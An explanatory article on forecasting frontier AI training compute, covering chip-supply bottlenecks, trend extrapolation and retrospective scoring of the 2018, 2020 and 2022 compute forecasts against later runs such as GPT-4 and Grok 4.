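# Forecasting AI Training Compute: Chip-Supply Models and Trend Extrapolation

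## Training compute, chip supply and how to score a forecast

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with decimals. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1e25 (2.1 × 10^25) FLOP. A frontier run is a training run that is among the largest at its date. The size of future frontier runs matters outside the chip industry because models trained with more compute and data have consistently performed better, and because the European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP.

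Some forecasters of training compute extend the historical growth rate, which has been four- to fivefold a year. Others estimate how many chips factories will be able to make, or divide the money a developer could spend by the price of computation. Much of the public data for checking these forecasts comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that has kept databases of AI models, chips and data centres since 2021.

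### The arithmetic of a training run

Four quantities fix the compute of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × run time

A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP per second it could perform if it never had to wait for data. During training, chips wait for data from memory and from one another, so utilisation, the fraction of peak speed achieved, stays well below 1. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* assumed 40%, which is a reasonable figure for an example.

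Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most widely in 2023 and 2024. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 = 4e19 FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.5e26 FLOP. By Epoch AI's count, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. xAI released Grok 3 the following February, and the estimate for its training run, 4.6e26 FLOP, is about a third higher than in this example.

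The number format is easy to get wrong. A chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers have half as many bits, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, so with 8-bit numbers the H100's peak is about 2e15 FLOP per second. The same cluster, at the same utilisation and for the same hundred days, would perform about 6.9e26 FLOP. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates of a run but not the number format can be wrong by a factor of two for that reason alone.

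Training compute can grow only through these terms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, attributes the growth since 2020 to more chips working in parallel, longer runs and more powerful chips. Run length has less room to grow than the other two. If a 100-day run became four times longer each year, it would last more than four years after two increases. Most future growth must therefore come from the number of chips and their speed, which both depend on what factories can produce.

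### From wafers to chips

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It manufactures chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. What people usually call an AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, and making one requires three inputs.

The computing part begins as a logic wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across on which TSMC prints circuits. AI chips use the company's 5 nm and 3 nm process families, N5 and N3. TSMC cuts each wafer into rectangular dies, typically getting dozens of usable ones when making AI chips. Some dies are defective, and in the methodology for its chip component data, Epoch AI puts the share that pass testing at 50 to 85%, with larger dies failing more often.

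High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the computing die and consists of stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC packages the computing dies and memory together using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on an interposer, a base layer that carries the wiring between them. CoWoS uses separate wafers, each of which holds several packages. The mature version of the process succeeds 95 to 99% of the time, while the newer version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips started with a lower success rate that improved through 2025. When a package fails, its computing dies and memory are lost too, so packaging losses increase the need for every input.

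For a single type of chip, output over a period is the smallest of these quantities:

- logic wafers × chips per logic wafer × die yield × packaging yield
- CoWoS wafers × packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield
- gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes per chip × packaging yield

Epoch AI uses the same relations to work out from chip sales how many wafers and how much memory the designers must have used. A forecaster uses them in the other direction, to estimate chip output from the supply of inputs. If a month's supply of logic is enough for 400,000 chips, packaging for 300,000 and memory for 250,000, the industry makes 250,000 chips, and adding another packaging line would not increase output. Memory is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits total output.

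The binding constraint on chip supply can change within a year. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used 98% of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and from the spring of 2025 the designers' share stayed between 83 and 86%. Meanwhile, their share of the world's HBM rose from roughly two thirds through most of 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Chip design was part of the cause. A Blackwell B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and an H100 has 80, but the B300 has only about two and a half times the computing power, so it needs some 40% more memory per unit of computing power.

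AI chips took only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic output in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers combined. The logic term in the formula therefore depends more on how many wafers TSMC agrees to shift from phones and other products to AI than on how many it can make. That shift is a commercial decision, which is harder to forecast from construction plans.

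Each input goes into production weeks before the finished chip is sold, and buyers then need time to install the chip. Wafer output in January therefore gives an analyst some information about the largest training runs that autumn. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold 10 weeks after its logic wafer is completed (with a range of 8 to 14) and 8 weeks after the packaging stage, where the memory joins the chip. These figures exclude the time TSMC needs to fabricate the wafer. For installation, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites the cloud company CoreWeave, which in May 2025 reported about three months between delivery and first revenue and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. With the slower figure, a wafer completed on 1 January becomes a sold chip in mid-March and a working one in mid-June. If the chip immediately joins a 100-day training run,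 that run ends in late September.

Chips that have already used up wafers, packaging and memory can also get stuck between factory and customer. American export rules stranded about 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips in April 2025, and Reuters reported that the company had about 700,000 unsold H200s in inventory at the end of that year.

### What each method assumes

Trend extrapolation fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time and extends it. If the largest run today uses C FLOP and growth is g-fold a year, the forecast for t years ahead is C × g^t. The method uses no data on chip factories. It assumes that the combined effect of the causes of growth will stay the same, even if one weakens and another replaces it. The forecast also depends heavily on g. Epoch AI estimates that g has been 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4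 to 6. That interval implies growth of 16- to 36-fold over two years, which is tolerable, but about 1,000- to 7,800-fold over five years, when the top of the range is more than seven times the bottom.

A supply model forecasts compute from the bottom up, starting with factory capacity. The analyst takes the capacity that TSMC and the memory makers plan to have, applies the formula above, and adds the resulting chips to those already in use. This requires knowing both the binding constraint and the planned capacity, and the companies publish neither directly. For packaging, Epoch AI interpolates linearly between industry reports of year-end capacity, which were 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers,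 which implies about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. Over the year, the two sets of 3 nm estimates differed by 4 to 13%. Errors of that size do little harm to a forecast, but picking the wrong constraint can make it badly wrong. This would have happened to an analyst who saw full packaging lines in early 2025 and projected the rest of the year from packaging alone.

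### The two outcome series

Forecasts of training compute and chip supply have to be scored against estimates of what happened. The table covers frontier training runs and the world's chip stock, which is the total of all AI chips sold or in operation at a given date, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100. The data on frontier runs come mainly from Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP. The chip stock is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, and the latest growth figure comes from *AI chips*, Epoch AI's page of current findings.

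| Date | Outcome | Size | Growth per year since the row above | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1e23 FLOP | – | Published model size and data |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1e25 FLOP | 4.5× | Epoch AI; hardware and run time, low precision |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6e26 FLOP | 5.0× | Epoch AI; high precision |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5e26 FLOP | too soon after Grok 3 for a yearly rate | Epoch AI |
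| End of 2022 | World chip stock | 0.28 million H100e | – | Epoch AI; sales since January 2022 only |
| End of 2023 | World chip stock | 1.57 million H100e | 5.6× (overstated) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | World chip stock | 6.9 million H100e | 4.4× (overstated) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | World chip stock | about 20 million H100e | 2.9× | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | World computing capacity | growth figure only | 2.6× over a year | Epoch AI |

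GPT-3's training compute is the easiest to calculate because OpenAI published that the model has 175 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15e23 operations. Developers have since become more secretive. Epoch AI had to calculate GPT-4's compute from estimated hardware and training time, and it labels the result low-precision. For xAI's models, it could use the company's own statements about hardware and schedule.

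When even the hardware used to train a model is unknown, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this procedure by hiding the known compute of several models and trying to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6e24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.0e24. None of the estimates for the four runs in the table depends on this procedure, but those for many of the other models on the list do.

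Grok 4 is the largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary, but outsiders can only call it the largest known run. Public information on closed models is scarcer after early 2025, and estimates for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and later models are disputed. The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. A line through only GPT-3 and Grok 4 rises about 4.2-fold a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, probably because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Epoch AI fits its trend to the five largest models at each date, which reduces the effect of any single model.

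Epoch AI estimates the stock of AI chips mostly from financial data. For Nvidia, it takes the AI computing revenue that the company reports each quarter, splits it among chip types using management's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price, for instance $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. It estimates Google's purchases from the accounts of Broadcom, Google's partner in chip design. Its figures for Amazon are the weakest. The method can be checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is good agreement for figures derived from revenue, although the 15% shortfall for Blackwell is too large to be explained by rounding.

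Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales database, the source of these numbers, extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The database counts chips delivered, whether or not they are running, and ignores retirements, which matter little while the stock grows this fast. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. Epoch AI defines the H100e by 8-bit speed, while the worked example above used 16-bit speed. The choice usually has little effect on a chip's speed relative to an H100, because most chips run roughly twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

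Epoch AI's sales data overstate growth in 2023 and 2024. The data begin in 2022, so the total for the end of that year omits all chips sold earlier. Epoch AI has separately estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. If that rate held in 2022, the true stock at the end of the year was closer to 0.5 million H100e than 0.28 million, and growth in 2023 was closer to 3.6-fold than 5.6-fold. This correction is rough because 2.3 is an average over several years in which growth varied. The 2024 rate is too high because the data first include Amazon, AMD and Huawei that year. The computing power of Nvidia and Google chips alone grew about 3.6-fold. Growth has therefore slowed since 2023 and 2024, but less sharply than the uncorrected totals show.

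Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would grow from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 50 million at the end of 2026. This total is a projection because the 2026 figures give only growth. Individual suppliers have grown faster for short periods. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, slightly more than worldwide sales in the last quarter of 2024.

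The same database shows how much a fitted trend depends on its starting year. An earlier fit by Epoch AI to quarterly sales since 2022 gave growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Its October 2026 fit starts in 2024 and gives 2.5-fold, because it leaves out the surge of 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Extended for two years, the older rate gives sales 1.7 times as high as the newer one. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

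### Measuring the error

Because training compute grows fivefold a year, a forecast of it should be scored by its ratio to the outcome rather than by the difference between them. Factor error is the outcome divided by the forecast, so a factor of 1 is exact, a factor above 1 means that the forecast was too low, and a factor below 1 means that it was too high. Suppose one forecaster had predicted 1e24 FLOP for GPT-4 and another had predicted 4e26 for Grok 3. The Grok 3 forecast would have missed by 6e25 FLOP, three times the GPT-4 forecast's miss of 2e25, even though it was far closer in proportion to the outcome. The factor errors would be 1.15 for the Grok 3 forecast and 21 for the GPT-4 forecast.

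A trend forecast from GPT-4 illustrates the measure. Starting from 2.1e25 FLOP in March 2023 and growing fivefold a year, the forecast reaches 4.6e26 in February 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 3. By July 2025 it reaches 8.8e26, against about 5e26 for Grok 4, a factor error of 0.57. The February match is weak evidence for the method, because the fivefold rate was fitted to data that extend past that date. A fair test has to use the growth rate that a forecaster could have known at the time. As the February and July results show, a smooth curve can score well or poorly depending on the month in which it is checked, because frontier training runs arrive in jumps.

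Large misses are easier to measure in orders of magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which a forecast is wrong. A factor of 10 is one order of magnitude and a factor of 2 is 0.3. Logarithms treat misses in both directions alike, which matters when averaging them. Factor errors of 10 and 0.1 have a mean of about 5, even though each forecast is off by one order of magnitude. Orders of magnitude are also easy to convert into time. Training compute has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 10 is off by about 17 months. Chip sales grow by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the same error is equivalent to two and a half years.

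A forecast's horizon also matters. A factor error of 4 after two years means the forecaster got yearly growth wrong by a factor of 2, but after eight years it means an error of only 19% in yearly growth. The data used to check a forecast also limit how precise its score can be. Chip sales are uncertain by about 1.5 times in either direction, so we cannot distinguish a supply forecast with a factor error of 1.3 from an exact one.

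Forecasts of chip output and forecasts of the largest training run need separate scores, because the largest run uses only a small share of the computing that the world's chips could do. Chips sold by mid-2025 totalled about 12.6 million H100e. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they could have performed more than 4e28 FLOP, nearly ninety times the estimate for Grok 4. The chips not used for Grok 4 belonged to other companies or did other work. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, including research and serving customers as well as training. Forecasting the largest run from chip supply therefore also requires guessing what fraction of the world's chips one developer can use and what fraction of those go to a single run.

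Errors in these steps can cancel. Suppose a forecaster expects a stock of 5 million H100e with 2% of it in the largest run, but the true figures are 10 million and 1%. The forecast of the run is exactly right, at 100,000 H100e, although the forecast of chip supply is too low by a factor of 2. Someone who checked only the run would trust the supply model for the next forecast, in which both errors may well push the estimate in the same direction.

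## Extending the growth curve: the projections of 2018 and 2022

Much of the later work on the growth of training compute responds to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a short analysis of 15 machine learning systems from 2012 to 2017. The systems include AlexNet, an image classifier that popularised deep learning in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in October 2017. Where a paper described the network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it estimated them from the hardware and training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 4.7e17 and 5.0e17 FLOP.

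A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these estimates gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, so training compute was growing about 11.5-fold a year (2^(12/3.4)). OpenAI did not forecast compute for any particular year. It cautioned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought the world's hardware budgets could support several more years of it.

### Carrying the 2018 line forward

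OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero took more than 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, or about 1.5e23 FLOP. GPT-3 appeared 31 months later, enough time for 9.2 doublings, or growth of about 590-fold. The trend therefore gives 8.9e25 FLOP for the largest run of May 2020, whereas GPT-3 took 3.1e23. By the time of GPT-4, the trend gives 8.4e28 FLOP, about 4,000 times the estimate for that model.

Starting from AlphaGo Zero makes the projection look worse, because AlphaGo Zero lay well above OpenAI's fitted line. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, extended the line itself and found that staying on it in the spring of 2021 would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3. Growth at the same rate from AlphaGo Zero gives about 2,500 times GPT-3 for the same date. The table scores both versions, and its values for the fitted line are calculated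 backwards and forwards from Lyzhov's rough figure.

| Starting point | Forecast for GPT-3's date | Factor error | Forecast for GPT-4's date | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 8.9e25 FLOP | 0.0035 | 8.4e28 FLOP | 0.00025 |
| OpenAI's fitted line | about 4e24 FLOP | 0.08 | about 3.5e27 FLOP | 0.006 |

Even the more favorable version was an order of magnitude too high after two and a half years and two orders too high after five. Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute is too small to explain the error, because the fitted line missed by a factor of about 170. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its guide to calculating training compute, classes the GPT-4 figure as speculative, which means a 90% interval extending a factor of 31 in either direction.

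The small sample is part of the explanation. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) repeated the fit for the same period with 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI used. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, but the 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, equivalent to between 19-fold and 3.8-fold growth per year. The larger sample was still too small to distinguish OpenAI's rate from the fourfold yearly growth that later data support, and OpenAI's single figure of 3.4 months did not show this uncertainty.

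The choice of systems also pulled the slope upwards. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero came at the end of the period, where a data point has most influence on a fitted line, and according to Epoch AI they used over ten times more compute than any model before them. Few developers wanted to spend that much. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, which came two and a half years later. When they excluded the seven unusually large systems of 2015 to 2017, the training compute of the other 24 doubled every 4.5 months, or grew 6.3-fold a year. The outliers therefore account for a good part of the excess, but not all of it.

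AlphaGo Zero's training compute is also uncertain. A later Epoch AI table of notable models lists it at 6.5e20 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of OpenAI's figure, probably because the table leaves out the games the system played against itself to generate training data, which used most of its compute. But the same table lists Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, at 6.6e21 FLOP, which still implies elevenfold growth a year from AlexNet. (OpenAI's similar figure for GNMT includes a guessed correction of about thirtyfold, because the production version used far more data.) From GNMT to GPT-3, growth was less than threefold a year. The largest runs seem to have grown very fast for a few years and then slowed.

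In 2024, Epoch AI offered an explanation for the slowdown, though it said it was not confident in it. Before about 2018, experiments were small compared with the computers that already existed, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of those computers. Beyond roughly 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If this explanation is right, more data from 2012 to 2017 would not have made the 2018 extrapolation accurate, because the conditions behind the growth were about to change.

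### The 2022 dataset

Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, about three times as many as any earlier dataset on training compute. They included a system if, for example, its paper had more than 1,000 citations or advanced the state of the art. They measured the uncertainty of each slope by refitting the line 1,000 times to resampled data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two.

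Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.6 months, growing 4.4-fold a year. The paper's summary rounds the doubling time to six months.

Training compute for the largest models seemed to grow more slowly. Sevilla and colleagues identified 16 to 20 large-scale systems, depending on the fit, that used far more compute than others of their time. They first chose these systems by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice. Compute for this group doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3-fold a year, with an interval from 1.6- to 2.9-fold. Possible reasons for the slower growth included the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters and limited budgets, but they thought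 it might also be noise.

The 4.4-fold annual slope turned out to predict frontier runs better than the 2.3-fold slope fitted to the largest models. A forecaster interested in the frontier would naturally have preferred the 2.3-fold slope, because the other was fitted to data that included academic models hundreds of times smaller. PaLM, a Google language model released in April 2022, took 2.5e24 FLOP and was the largest known run at the time. At 2.3-fold growth a year, the record in July 2025 would have been about 4e25 FLOP, but Grok 4 took about 13 times as much.

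### How the 2022 projection worked

Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla used this dataset for a projection to 2080, which Epoch AI published in 2022. They extended the growth of compute directly and assumed that it would eventually slow to the pace of Moore's law, whereas a well-known 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra forecast prices and spending separately.

The calculation starts from a log-linear fit to the systems since 2010, in which log C(t) rises in a straight line with slope g_DL. For the slower growth to come they took a rate g_M, the geometric mean of the pre-2010 slope and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling. The growth rate in year t is a mixture of the two:

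g(t) = g_DL^w × g_M^(1−w), where w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

R is the reversion date, around which growth becomes closer to Moore's law than to the fast trend. The weight w is 1 in 2022 and falls slowly at first. If R is 2030, w is still 0.93 at the start of 2025, and growth has slowed only from 4.4-fold to about 3.9-fold a year. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla describe w as one half at the reversion date, but their printed formula gives 0.61, so the slowdown comes slightly later than their description suggests.

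To choose R, they repeated an argument about affordability from Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. When compute grows much faster than its price falls, spending has to make up the difference, and spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. How long the fast trend can last therefore depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper:

| Scenario | Time for the price of computation to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast trend lasts | Weight |
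|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | about 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | about 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | about 18 years | 0.05 |

The weights are the authors' best guesses. They imply an average of 9.3 years, which puts the reversion in 2031. The authors then simulated 10,000 paths. For each, they drew a reversion date from the weighted mixture, refitted both growth rates to a random resample of the systems, and projected compute forward from its 2022 level.

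The median projection for 2025 was 10^25.90 FLOP, or 7.9e25, with an interval from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. For 2030 the median was 10^28.67 FLOP. The authors warned that "we present projections, not predictions", meaning they had worked out what past trends would imply without judging whether those trends would continue. They doubted the figures as predictions mainly because Moore's law might break down, which would make the projection too high.

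### Scoring the projection for 2025

Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP (10^26.7) to train, which is 6.3 times the median and 3.6 times the upper bound. This figure is uncertain because Epoch AI derives Grok 4's training resources, 246 million H100-hours, from xAI's often vague public statements and an assumption about how far the company scaled up from Grok 3. At the 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation from the previous section's example, those hours would amount to 3.5e26 FLOP, which is still well above the interval.

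The score depends heavily on what "2025" means. The projection's table shows none of Cotra's thresholds for transformative AI as passed in 2030, but the text puts the first crossing in August of that year, so the labels seem to refer to the beginning of each year. On 1 January 2025, the largest known run was still Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5.0e25 FLOP. The median was therefore too high by a factor of 1.6, and the outcome fell inside the interval. In February, Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI put above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 3.5e26 FLOP in its table of notable models and at 4.6e26 in its separate list of models above 1e25 FLOP. Even on the lower figure, the median was too low by a factor of 4.4 within seven weeks of the start of the year.

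The interval was too narrow for a record that rises in large steps. The simulation varied the two growth rates and the reversion date, which describe the trend line, but left out the scatter of individual models around that line. The interval's upper bound was only 1.7 times the median, and a single large new cluster can raise the record by more than that factor, as xAI's did.

The table breaks down the sixfold gap between the 2025 median and Grok 4 by changing one assumption after another until the projection matches Grok 4's training compute. The median implies a starting value of about 1.1e24 FLOP at the beginning of 2022, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.0e24 for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan of December 2021.

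| Change to the projection | Raises the forecast by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Extend it from 1 January to 9 July 2025 | 2.0 |
| Remove the assumed slowdown | 1.2 |
| Start from PaLM in April 2022 | 1.6 |
| Raise growth from 4.4- to 5.1-fold a year | 1.6 |

The reversion to Moore's law was the most elaborate part of the model but made the least difference. It could have had little effect within three and a half years, because even the bearish scenario kept the fast trend going until about 2030. The starting value and the slope each mattered more. The largest difference came from half a year of growth, which is not a model error if the labels refer to January.

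### Unbroken growth from PaLM

A much simpler forecast starts with PaLM's training compute and multiplies it by four or five each year, with no slowdown. Its results are closer to the compute used in later record runs.

| Date and largest known run | Size | Forecast at 4× a year | Factor error | Forecast at 5× a year | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 9.3e24 | 2.3 | 1.1e25 | 1.8 |
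| December 2023, Gemini Ultra | 5.0e25 | 2.5e25 | 2.0 | 3.7e25 | 1.4 |
| 1 January 2025, still Gemini Ultra | 5.0e25 | 1.1e26 | 0.45 | 2.1e26 | 0.24 |
| February 2025, Grok 3 | 3.5e26 | 1.3e26 | 2.6 | 2.6e26 | 1.4 |
| July 2025, Grok 4 | 5e26 | 2.3e26 | 2.2 | 4.8e26 | 1.0 |

The fivefold-growth curve was within a factor of two of each new record on the day the record was set. On 1 January 2025, after a year without a new record, the curve was four times too high, so its near-perfect match with Grok 4 is partly due to the date of the comparison.

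It also depends partly on hindsight. Anyone in mid-2022 could have started from PaLM, since the rule of starting from the largest known run requires no knowledge of the future. But PaLM had just raised the record, which raises every later forecast. Starting from ERNIE 3.0 Titan instead, fivefold annual growth would have given 3.0e26 FLOP for July 2025, off by a factor of 1.7. A forecaster in 2022 could also have used a fourfold rate, the rounded result of Sevilla and colleagues' fit to all models since 2010, but applying it to the frontier meant ignoring their slower fit for large models. A fivefold rate had much less support at the time and comes mostly from later analyses.

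Few careful forecasters in 2022 would have confidently left out the slowdown. The 2018 trend had recently failed, and Lohn and Musser of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that year that a slowdown might already have begun because of costs and the limited supply of AI chips. The fourfold column therefore shows what a forecaster could fairly have produced in 2022. Its projections were 2 to 2.6 times too low at each new record, a far smaller error than the 2018 line's over a similar horizon.

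### How the fitted rate has changed

In May 2024 Epoch AI refitted the trend with 333 compute estimates, more than three times as many as in 2022, and recommended a rate of four- to fivefold a year. It also changed its definition of a frontier model, from one well above the average of its period to one among the ten largest at its release. With the same 2024 data, growth since 2010 is 3.7-fold a year under the old definition and 5.3-fold under the new one. Adding two years of new models changed the rate for the full dataset by less, from 4.4- to 4.1-fold a year.

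| Fit | Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | All milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date | 2010–2024 | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo systems | since 2018 | 4.2× |
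| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, with the two AlphaGo systems | since 2018 | 3.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | since mid-2020 | 5.0× |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× |

The two AlphaGo systems distort the trend in opposite directions depending on where they fall in the period. They made growth look faster in OpenAI's data because they came at the end. In the period since 2018 they fall near the beginning, so later models start from a high base and growth looks slower. Including them lowers the estimate for this period from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than three over five years.

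The type of model matters just as much. Training compute for all notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that nearly all of them use. Language models were catching up from far below the largest game-playing and vision models. Once they reached the frontier, around the time of GPT-3, compute growth among the largest language models fell to about fivefold a year. A forecaster who extended the faster rate from GPT-3 would have repeated OpenAI's 2018 mistake by treating a period of catching up as permanent.

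By contrast, the number of models counted as frontier hardly affects the result. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the five largest models to the twenty largest, and the growth rate since 2010 stayed between 5.2- and 5.4-fold a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis found growth of about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which changed little when the start was moved to 2017 or 2019.

Epoch AI also checked its recommended rate against models already in the data. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by GPT-4's date and 4e25 to 8e25 by Gemini Ultra's, and the estimated training compute of each model falls within its range. But these models had helped to set the rate. A fairer test of what trend extrapolation could offer in 2020 uses only the data from before GPT-3, in which Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extended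 to GPT-4's date, those rates give 8e24 FLOP, which is 2.6 times too low, and 6.9e25 FLOP, which is about three times too high. By July 2025 the two projections are fifty times apart, with 1.2e26 FLOP about four times too low for Grok 4 and 6.1e27 FLOP about twelve times too high.

The November 2026 rate of fivefold a year matches the 2024 estimate for the largest language models, although this does not establish whether the latest runs have kept to it. The sources of the growth may be less stable than the total. Epoch AI's breakdown of the trend since 2018 estimated that chip speed rose 1.4-fold a year, the number of chips 1.7-fold and the length of training runs 1.5-fold. Longer runs therefore accounted for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If run length stopped increasing while chip speed and the number of chips kept growing at the same rates, training compute would grow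 only about 2.4-fold a year.

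## Forecasts from budgets and chip prices: 2020 to 2022

Some forecasters start with money. They multiply what a developer will spend on its largest run by the computation that a dollar buys:

training compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

Trend extrapolation assumes that somebody will keep paying for larger runs, and a supply model assumes that somebody will buy the chips. A budget-based forecast makes spending explicit and multiplies it by the amount of computation a dollar buys. If spending doubles in a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, training compute triples.

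The second term, FLOP per dollar, depends on how one counts. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an illustrative price that the calculations below also use, and runs at 40% utilisation, a dollar buys 1e15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 2 = 7.2e17 FLOP. Buying the chip for $30,000 and running it continuously at peak speed for four years gives 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar, nearly six times as much, but that figure leaves out idle time and the cost of servers, networking and electricity. Forecasters have used both conventions, so how accurate a price forecast looks can depend on which one is used to judge it.

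### Cotra's forecast for 2025

In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could afford the computation to train AI that would transform the economy. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of such forecasts, the most expensive published training run at the time was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, at roughly $1 million. Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, with $300 million as a conservative figure. Reaching $1 billion by then would require spending to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google.

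Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and reach 4e17 in 2025. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she called her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates, because she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts.

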